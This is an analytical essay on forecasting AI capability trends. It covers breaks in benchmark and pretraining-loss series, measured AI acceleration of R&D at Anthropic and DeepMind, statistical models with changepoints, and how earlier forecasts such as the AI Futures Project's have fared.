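Other series show the break at a different date or size. Epoch AI finds that the ECI's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024, while the growth rate of METR's time horizon rose by 40% in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons* describes a larger change, with the doubling time falling from seven months to 3.5 months for recent models. The ECI and METR's time horizons cover many of the same models and measure similar skills, so neither independently confirms the other.

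The cause is also less certain than the timing suggests, because April 2024 is several months before the first reasoning models. Another comment under the same post suggests that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, had already improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet at programming before models learned to write out long chains of reasoning. If so, a forecaster who placed the break at the arrival of reasoning models would date it slightly too late and overestimate the slope before it.

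### A hindcast with OpenAI's loss series

Pretraining loss shows a later and sharper break. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined lines to the series, leaving out one internal model. In their fit, the loss falls 7.1 times faster after February 2026 than before.

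We can use the series for a simple hindcast of when OpenAI would reach 0.8. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, GPT-4o and o1 had losses of about 0.904, o3 had 0.902, and GPT-4.5 had 0.876. Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so we can put GPT-5.2 at roughly 0.90. If we plot these five models by release date, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a least-squares line through them falls by 0.023 a year, close to the slope that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found before the break.

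That line reaches 0.8 in mid-2029, but OpenAI reached that loss at least two and a half years earlier, by November 2026. Even with uncertainty in both coefficients of the line, the forecast gives only about a 3% probability of reaching 0.8 by November 2026, and less than 1% of reaching 0.76, the loss of the model that began to produce OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics.

A stationary GP would not have helped, because GPT-5.2's loss was 0.02 above the trend line and the GP would have raised its forecast for the following months. Changing the trend doesn't help much either. If the loss has a floor of 0.5 and the logarithm of the distance to it falls in a straight line, the crossing moves to mid-2030. If GPT-3.5 is left out of the fit, the line is so flat that it doesn't reach 0.8 until around 2042. The hindcast is an unusually hard test because the data end just before the break, but forecasters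 can't choose where their data end relative to a break.

The flat early trend also makes the sevenfold figure less certain than the new pace itself. In the hindcast, the early slope of 0.023 has a standard error of 0.010. If the true slope were one standard error higher or lower, the later fall of 0.156 a year would be about five or twelve times as fast as the early one.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. A small fixed dataset gives every model about the same sampling error, so it cannot easily create a bend. The switch to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is more troubling. If the new tokenizer split the code into pieces 5% longer, each piece would be harder to predict, and a loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.86 on the old tokenizer. Progress before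 2026 would then have been faster than it looks. The switch cannot explain the fall in 2026, which came long afterwards.

The composition of the training data could also distort the series. OpenAI left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly because their training data make code a poor measure of their general ability. A later shift towards code would lower the loss on this dataset without an equal gain on other text. But Microsoft reports 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on the same data and tokenizer, which suggests that low values are not peculiar to OpenAI's models. The break is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

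### Whether the new pace will last

OpenAI credits the faster fall mostly to long-term investment, but says AI also contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The forum user gw points out that the break coincides with a model called Spud, from around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, the company is working through a backlog of delayed ideas and compute, and the pace should slow once the backlog is used up.

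OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the new pace, but in 2.7 years at the old one. Both accounts describe the same curve up to now, so a forecaster can't tell from past scores which is right. The forecaster can give each some weight, or model the backlog as a temporary rise in slope that ends at an uncertain date.

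A break in the loss trend may not appear on a capability scale. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published loss curves for Anthropic's Claude models and compared them with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127 and its o3 scored 149, although their losses differed by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than both but scored 137. Reinforcement learning can raise capability without changing the base model's loss, so the trends in loss and capability can break at different times, as they apparently did in 2024 and 2026.

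METR's researchers have suggested another reason why the scales diverge, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain why the loss series breaks from its trend while the ECI does not. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. A break in loss should therefore raise a forecaster's probability of a break in capability, but should not automatically change the capability trend by the same factor.

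### When AI speeds up its own development

Faster progress may also come from AI systems that help build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this possibility. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

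The main public evidence is the AECI, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only part of the uncertainty, because the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices of analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With models from all developers, the estimate is 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. The first explanation would mean that part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the baseline.

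METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes most of the current speedup, perhaps 80%, to AI. If the pace has doubled, that share implies other causes alone would have raised it by about 20%. But METR thinks those causes probably played a large role in the first months of the acceleration, in late 2025. It also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

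Readers cannot fully check these judgements, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors. Accepting the conclusion about AI's share therefore takes more trust in METR than accepting the slope of the AECI does.

The same points may also contain a jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's chart and finds that a jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits it well. METR's fitted trend rises by roughly 15 points a year before the acceleration and about 29 after it. To gain another 30 points, Anthropic would need 12 months on METR's trend, 14 months with a slope only 1.63 times the old one, and two years at the old pace. The jump has already happened, so it should raise the forecast's starting level but not its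 slope.

Google DeepMind appears to reach the opposite conclusion in its October 2026 report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. According to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), DeepMind found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole. Its index of 92 tests rose by 0.091 points per month before April 1, 2026, and by 0.118 points per month afterward, but the difference was not statistically significant. DeepMind attributes Argon's above-trend score to greater investment and computing power.

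These results conflict less than they seem to. DeepMind estimates a 30% increase, the same as the low figure that METR said would not surprise it. Six months is also a short time to measure a slope. Suppose a company tests ten models a year, capability grows by three doublings a year, each score has an error of 0.3 doublings, and the earlier slope is known exactly. After six months, the new slope has a standard error of 24%, so a 30% increase is barely larger than the error. After a year, the standard error falls to 10%, and the same increase is three times the error. DeepMind's data are compatible with both no acceleration and a moderate one.

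DeepMind's other evidence points to limited automation. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, and the share of code changes that developers delegated entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, but people still had to edit or contribute to about 88% of changes. The assessment also relied on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists. But by the end of November, the company's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting self-improvement with driving the recent leap in its models, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). An executive's interview is weaker evidence than a measured series, but it is a reason to repeat the measurement soon.

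### Writing the feedback into the trend

A forecaster who believes in the feedback can make the pace depend on capability. Let x be the number of doublings gained since today, v today's pace, and k the number of doublings after which the pace itself doubles:

dx/dt = v · 2^(x/k)

Solving this equation for the time to gain D doublings gives

t = (k / (v ln 2)) · (1 − 2^(−D/k))

The table uses a current pace of three doublings a year.

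| Pace doubles after | Time to 167 hours | Time to 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| never | 9.5 months | 52 months |
| 12 doublings | 8.9 months | 36 months |
| 6 doublings | 8.3 months | 27 months |
| 3 doublings | 7.3 months | 16 months |

Feedback changes the near date by about two months at most, but it can cut the wait for the distant threshold by more than two thirds. METR's study gives a rough value for k. It estimates that Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in one year and ended up at about twice its earlier pace. If the earlier pace was three doublings a year, that progress amounts to six doublings, and k would be about six if AI caused the whole speedup. AI did not cause all of it, so six is probably too low. With k = 6, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, which is close to the shrinkage Lifland and Jurkovic assumed in their superexponential scenario. The feedback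 model is therefore about as sensitive as theirs, but it connects the assumption to something researchers can measure.

The equation also assumes that research stays equally responsive to help from AI. In the research model of Whitfill and colleagues, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A is proportional to E^λ/A^b, where E is research input and b describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI supplies research input in proportion to A^φ, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(φλ − b). Progress accelerates if φλ is larger than b and slows if it is smaller. Forecasters can therefore agree about how useful AI is today but disagree about whether the feedback sustains itself.

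The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up also limit the overall speedup. If AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole is only 1/(0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2 times faster. OpenAI finds that its agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involve writing code to run finished models. This unevenness helps explain why respondents to informal polls at Anthropic reported personal speedups of up to 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence, while the company as a whole sped up about twofold.

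Larger feedback models include more of these mechanisms, but each mechanism adds parameters that capability data barely constrain. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa simplified the AI Futures Project's model to eight parameters. That is still a lot to estimate from a dozen frontier models, so most of the values must come from other evidence or from judgement. The simplified model's main forecast, according to METR's *Notes*, is 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. METR's study of Anthropic appeared nine months after the simplified model, so a forecaster who uses such a model should update its assumptions about current automation.

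### Trends and kernels with breaks

When the cause of a change is unclear, the forecaster can model the break directly. The simplest version adds a change of slope δ at date τ:

m(t) = a + bt + δ(t − τ)₊

The last term is zero before τ and δ(t − τ) afterwards. For a fixed τ, the trend is still a weighted sum of known functions, so the formulas for an uncertain trend apply exactly, with one more coefficient. If τ is unknown, the forecaster repeats the calculation for many possible dates and weights each result by the date's prior probability and its fit to the data. Using only the best-fitting date would make the forecast overconfident, because the best-fitting break in a noisy series may not be real.

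The main drawback of a piecewise trend is that only the scores after the break determine the new slope. It also treats the latest slope as permanent, so it fits the past break but allows for another one no better than the original line did.

A changepoint kernel lets the deviations change their size and length scale:

k(t, t′) = (1 − w(t))(1 − w(t′)) k₁(t, t′) + w(t)w(t′) k₂(t, t′)

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 around the date of the change, so k₁ governs the early period and k₂ the later one. If the change is abrupt, deviations before it are uncorrelated with deviations after it, so a model's earlier lead does not help predict later deviations. This is reasonable if a new training method has replaced the old one. But with nine scores before the change and three after, those three must determine the size and length scale of k₂, so the estimates will depend almost entirely on the priors.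 This kernel also does not change the slope of the trend, so it does not replace the term δ(t − τ)₊.

To allow for future breaks, the forecaster can let changes of slope arrive at random. If they arrive at rate λ, and their sizes have mean zero and standard deviation δ, the variance they add to the level after t years is

λδ²t³/3

This is also how the variance grows under integrated Brownian motion, a GP whose slope changes in countless tiny steps. The two models have the same forecast band but distribute probability differently within it. With λ = 0.5 a year and δ = 1.3 doublings a year, roughly the change from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time, both have a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings after two years. The GP gives a 5% probability that the curve ends within a tenth of a doubling of the old trend, while the model with separate breaks gives at least 37%, the chance that no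 break has occurred. When breaks are rare, a forecaster should simulate them individually instead of relying on a GP with the same variance.

Another option is to model deviations with a heavy-tailed distribution. A Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom gives a 2% probability to a value more than three scale units above the centre, compared with 0.13% for a normal distribution. A Student-t process applies this idea to whole curves. Unlike a GP with a fixed kernel, it widens its forecast when past scores fit badly. For example, a process with five degrees of freedom might be fitted to 12 scores. If the squared deviations of those scores, adjusted for their correlations, are twice as large as expected, the standard deviation of the forecast grows by a third.

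This protects against surprises but does not predict which way progress will go. If the forecaster puts the heavy tails in the measurement noise, the model can treat the first few scores after a real break as outliers, which makes it slower than an ordinary GP to adjust to the new slope.

### How often to expect a break

Forecasting with random breaks requires an assumption about how frequent they are. If breaks occur independently at rate λ per year, the probability of none in t years is e^(−λt). At 0.5 breaks a year, the probability of no break in two years is 37%.

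Past AI data only loosely constrain λ, the yearly rate of breaks in the trend. METR's time-horizon data cover nearly eight years. If that period contains one break, the 95% interval for λ runs from 0.003 to 0.72 a year. If faster progress since late 2025 counts as a second break, the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.93. A rate of 0.5 falls within both intervals but implies about four breaks in the period, so something like 0.2 to 0.3 fits the record better. AI-assisted research is a reason to use a higher rate for the next few years. The rate also depends on what counts as a break, because small changes in slope are more common than large ones and harder to detect.

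In the next table, the current doubling time is again four months, and the rate is the higher one, 0.5 a year. The table assumes that the first break either doubles or halves the pace and that no second break follows.

| | 167 hours | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Date without a break | 9.5 months | 52 months |
| Probability of no break by that date | 67% | 12% |
| Median date if the break doubles the pace | 9.5 months | 34 months |
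| Median date if the break halves the pace | 9.5 months | 87 months |

The median for the near threshold stays the same because a break before the crossing is less likely than not. For the distant threshold, a break is almost certain at this rate, and the median shifts by more than four years depending on whether progress speeds up or slows down. A forecaster who considers the two equally likely therefore needs a very wide distribution, even if they know the current slope precisely.

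We cannot predict the direction or size of a first break from the scores before it. Until the break, the curve is the same straight line whether the slope will later double, halve or stay the same. The observed scores are equally probable in all three cases, so the relative weights of those cases stay the same as in the prior. More frequent or more precise measurements before the break would not help.

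A quiet period gives some information about the rate of breaks. Five years without a break are 7.4 times as probable at a rate of 0.1 a year as at 0.5. They are still compatible with rates up to about 0.6 a year, where the probability of five years without a break is 5%. Someone who fitted METR's horizons in early 2024 could have concluded that breaks were probably not very frequent, but could not have told from those horizons that the next one would be an acceleration.

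Forecasters have to learn about a coming break from its causes. Results from unreleased models, the progress of new training methods and direct measurements of AI's contribution to research can all change before the public frontier does. In its Anthropic study, METR saw no evidence of major limits from algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its view of those limits several times during the investigation and is not confident in that conclusion. A forecaster could use the finding to lower the probability of a slowdown in 2027, while keeping a substantial probability of one later.

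## How such forecasts have fared

Some published forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to check. They were based on parametric trends, judgement or both, so checking them tests the kind of curve a GP would use as its prior mean, not the GP itself. Most also predicted the score on a given date rather than the date a given score would be reached, and a modest error in the score can correspond to a large error in the date.

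### Scoring a predicted date

A forecast of a crossing date gives F(t), the probability that the crossing happens by date t, and the corresponding density p(t). If the crossing happens on date T, the log score is ln p(T), which is higher when the forecast put more density on T. The log score heavily penalizes overconfidence.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole distribution with the outcome:

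CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ T])² dt

The term 1[t ≥ T] is 0 before the crossing and 1 from then on. The CRPS is measured in units of time, and lower is better. For a forecast of a single date, it equals the number of months by which the forecast missed. Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

If the threshold has not been reached by the scoring date c, the log score becomes ln(1 − F(c)), and the CRPS integral stops at c. Leaving out such thresholds would make forecasters who tend to predict early dates look better than they are, because the crossings that have already happened are disproportionately the early ones.

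The table shows scores for two invented forecasts. Both are normal distributions with the same median date, but one has a standard deviation of 3 months and the other has a standard deviation of 12 months. The log scores use months as the unit and are comparable only within a row.

| Outcome | Log score, SD 3 | Log score, SD 12 | CRPS, SD 3 | CRPS, SD 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed on the median date | −2.0 | −3.4 | 0.7 months | 2.8 months |
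| Crossed six months later | −4.0 | −3.5 | 4.4 months | 4.0 months |
| Still not crossed six months later | −3.8 | −1.2 | 4.4 months | 3.6 months |

If a forecast gives 20% to "never", its cumulative probability F levels off at 0.8 instead of 1. Once F has levelled off and the crossing has happened, each further month adds 0.2² = 0.04 months to the CRPS, so the score grows without limit. The scorer therefore has to choose a final date in advance and stop the integral there.

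Interval coverage is a simpler check. About nine in ten crossings should fall inside a forecaster's 90% intervals. But very wide intervals can pass this test and still be useless, so coverage should accompany one of the other scores.

### Why a few crossings say little

If a forecaster's 90% intervals do cover 90% of outcomes, five out of five independent crossings will fall inside them 59% of the time. If the intervals cover only 70% of outcomes, this will happen 17% of the time. A perfect record on five crossings is therefore only 3.5 times as likely with 90% coverage as with 70%.

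Crossings on one AI scale are also far from independent. Someone who predicted in early 2024 when the time horizon would reach one, two, four and eight hours, and missed that year's acceleration, would have been late on all four. If n errors each have correlation ρ with the others, their average is about as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.8, ten crossings count as 1.2.

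Repeating a forecast adds few independent tests. A forecaster who looks one year ahead every month for three years makes 36 forecasts but tests them on only three or four separate years. Epoch AI's expanding-window test has the same limitation. Comparing two methods on the same threshold crossings removes some of the luck that affects both, but a single break in the trend can still decide which method does better.

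### Benchmark forecasts for the start of 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to forecast benchmark scores. Two use an S-curve to predict scores directly from release date or training compute. The other four first predict a measure of general ability with a straight line, then convert it to a benchmark score with an S-curve. That measure is either a model's Elo rating, based on people's votes between pairs of answers, or the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the variation between models.

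The researchers sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, then fitted each method to the earlier groups and used it to predict the next one. The table shows the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

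The ranking is uncertain because few models were at the frontier and some test periods lasted only two months. The researchers based their real forecast on the second-best method, which used release date and Elo, because almost all frontier models had public Elo ratings.

They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, the effort put into getting the best performance from a model with tools, prompts and extra computation. The next table compares their forecasts for January 2026 with the best scores at the end of 2025, as reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. It also shows the median answers from a survey of 421 people about the same benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests models on repairs to real Python software, and Cybench tests them on tasks from hacking competitions. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts.

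| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Survey median | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The paper's list of contributions gives 55% and 85% for SWE-bench Verified, but its abstract and results give the figures in the table.

The outcomes are the best public results, so the fair comparison is with the high-elicitation forecasts. These were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Assuming no change from the best scores just before 2025, which were 71.7% and 35%, would have given forecasts 9 and 47 points too low. Using the trend therefore improved the forecast a great deal on Cybench but only a little on SWE-bench Verified.

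The SWE-bench forecast of 87% may have been too high because its S-curve could rise to 100%. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5–10% of the questions are flawed. Multiplying the forecast by a ceiling of 93% gives 81%, almost exactly the actual score, though refitting the curve with that ceiling would also change its slope. Epoch doubts that flawed questions alone held scores to about 80%.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that AI would reach a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI passed that score by the end of 2025, about a year before the central date but inside the interval. The interval spans nearly eight years, so a result inside it is only weak evidence that the forecast was good. The reported score also covers only five of the seven tasks, so the test was not quite the same as the one forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic had said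 in April 2025 that the data behind the forecast probably made it too conservative.

The survey median was much closer on RE-Bench and slightly worse on the other two. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so accuracy on one-year benchmark forecasts doesn't show whose predictions of human-level AI to trust. The survey was less accurate on economic effects than on benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

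### Simple baselines and distant forecasts

A forecasting method should at least beat persistence, the rule that the next value will equal the latest one. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested this rule on 19 open models and 12 datasets whose questions have dates. Persistence cut the average error by about a third in yearly data and a fifth in monthly data, compared with averaging all past scores. Every time-series method tested, from a straight line to a large pretrained forecasting model, did better than persistence in the monthly data.

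The study concerns fixed models whose scores change because the test material changes, not progress at the AI frontier. It supports giving recent data more weight, but the frontier has a strong trend that averages and persistence both miss. Persistence predicts that the record will stay at its latest value, so it can't produce a date for crossing a higher threshold. The natural baseline for a date is a random walk with drift, which starts from the latest score and adds the average past growth.

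Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this kind of forecast on 53 technologies. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift and correlated steps, made forecasts from many past dates, and compared them with the actual costs. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility and the forecast horizon, the errors from different technologies followed roughly the same distribution.

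With independent yearly steps, we can derive how the error grows. Let K be the standard deviation of one year's change, and suppose the forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes. After τ years, the forecast error has variance

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from the error in the drift. When the drift is estimated from five yearly changes, the standard deviation is five times as large at ten years as at one year, and nine times as large at twenty. If the drift were known exactly, it would be only 3.2 times as large at ten years and 4.5 times as large at twenty.

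These hindcasts cover many separate technologies, which AI data cannot, so forecasters can use them to check whether their intervals have the right width. They are evidence against a GP whose band stops widening because the forecaster treats the trend as known. It is less clear whether forecast errors for AI would follow the same distribution, because few of those technologies could speed up their own development.

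*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extended the frontier trend from September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. The start date was chosen as a deliberately hard test because reasoning models were just arriving.

The error looks larger when expressed as a date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on the study's scale in June 2024, and GPT-5 scored 2.65 in August 2025. If the frontier had kept rising at its slope from before the April 2024 break, it would have reached GPT-5's level around November 2026, about 15 months later than it did. This is a rough estimate, because a line fitted in September 2024 may have been somewhat steeper. In the hindcast of OpenAI's pretraining loss, a later break caused an error of at least two and a half years.

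Forecasters have also expected accelerations that did not happen. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which could have brought an eight-hour time horizon by August. The horizon did not reach eight hours by then. The doubling time fell from 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, so progress sped up, but much less than those arguments allowed.

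### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its forecasts several times since publishing *AI 2027* in April 2025. The forecasts combine simulation models with judgement and do not use a GP. The table shows the median dates of two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasts up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

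| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | Model corrections and evidence of AI slowing work down (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | New model, progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | New data and new parameter values |
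| August 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier | New model and new data |

Some movement towards later dates is normal. If the chance of a crossing is the same every month until it happens, the median stays the same distance away, so a year without a crossing moves it a year later. But Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later in nine months. Several newspapers made the change look bigger by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of the new one. When a distribution has a long late tail, the most likely year comes before the median.

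Much of the movement in forecasts in 2025 came from changes to the models. In May, Lifland's changes to the time-horizon model moved its median from 2027 to 2029. Lifland and Jurkovic later reported a coding error in how their simulation increased AI's contribution to research. In their example, AI should have sped up progress by a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code sped it up by a factor of 3.06. The error moved the model's median by about nine months. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the replacement model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor did, largely because it assumed smaller speedups before then.

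The April 2026 revision was based more on data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's new task suite and results for three new models. Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the 80% time horizon needed to automate coding from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. Lowering the required horizon alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace. It is partly a change to the forecasting model, because the new results affect the requirement only through Kokotajlo's judgement.

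In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on company revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The forecast dates hardly changed. In the simplest version of the uplift forecast, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when AI can fully automate coding. Uplift minus one would therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Kokotajlo's April median for the same milestone was mid-2028.

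Kokotajlo was more confident because the three methods agreed. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. It also estimates that events had moved at about 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*.

A forecaster can separate the effect of new data from the effect of a new model by running the old model on the new data before running the new model. Published revisions rarely include both runs, so the reasons in the table are only approximate.

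The largest change came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. All the forecasters now consider it likely that AI able to replace the best human researchers will arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

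One of their methods keeps only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speedup. This gives a median date of February 2027 for replacing human researchers, while their simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, the filter would keep fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulated futures. The result depends on futures that were very unlikely under the model, where its assumptions are least tested.

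The measurement is uncertain too. The low end of METR's range is a total acceleration of 1.3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, it contributes about 1.2 times, which is far less surprising given the August model's forecast. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reports an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objects that METR's redacted report "is missing too much".

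In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz thinks many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described rapid internal progress. That criticism is fair insofar as the evidence was public, but company statements are weaker evidence than an outside investigation.

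The project has also changed what it forecasts. It first predicted when a superhuman coder would arrive, then an automated coder, and now emphasises an AI researcher. Since August, it has also assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies slow development, a late crossing won't show that those forecasts were wrong.

Adding judgement to a model has had mixed results here. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the model gave December 2028. In August 2026, Lifland thought 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later, Lifland expected an even more capable system in 2027, which makes the model's earlier date look better.

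### Benchmark forecasts and real work

A forecast can be right about a benchmark and still mislead people about real work. Naam argues that this has happened with time horizons. AI's 80% horizon is about 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal research tasks and nine minutes on Google's, respectively 33 and 41 times shorter than on METR's scale. The OpenAI figure has been adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Naam also finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates real performance by a factor of more than 100. Benchmark tasks tend to be ones that a computer can grade, while much real work is harder to specify and check.

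If the gap stays constant, it delays a crossing by a fixed time. Factors of 33 and 41 are 5.0 and 5.4 doublings, or 20 to 21 months at four months per doubling. *AI 2027* had allowed for much of this delay. Lifland, one of its forecasters, estimated that a superhuman coder needs a six-month horizon on real tasks, timed against the best engineers, but raised the requirement to ten years on METR's scale, a factor of 20, or 4.3 doublings. On these numbers, Naam's larger gap would add only three to four months to Lifland's date.

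A growing gap would matter far more. The logistic fits to OpenAI's internal success rates imply that the 80% horizon doubles only about every 23 months. At that pace, going from 16 minutes to 167 hours would take 18 years, compared with about three years if the horizon doubled every four months. But that 80% estimate is very uncertain, and the 50% horizon in the same fits grew at about the same pace as on METR's scale. Naam's case is therefore stronger for highly reliable AI than for AI that succeeds half the time.

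The internal data may also understate progress. As models improve, researchers may give them harder or vaguer tasks of the same length, which would hold the success rate down. Giving each new model the same set of real tasks would show how much of the slow growth comes from this change in tasks.

Forecasting coding uplift avoids having to convert performance on benchmark tasks into performance on real work, and Lifland and colleagues had already made it their preferred method in August. But today's uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while an Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. The forecasters extrapolate uplift minus one, and on that measure the two values are 6.2 doublings apart. At five months per doubling, the choice between them moves the crossing date by 31 months.
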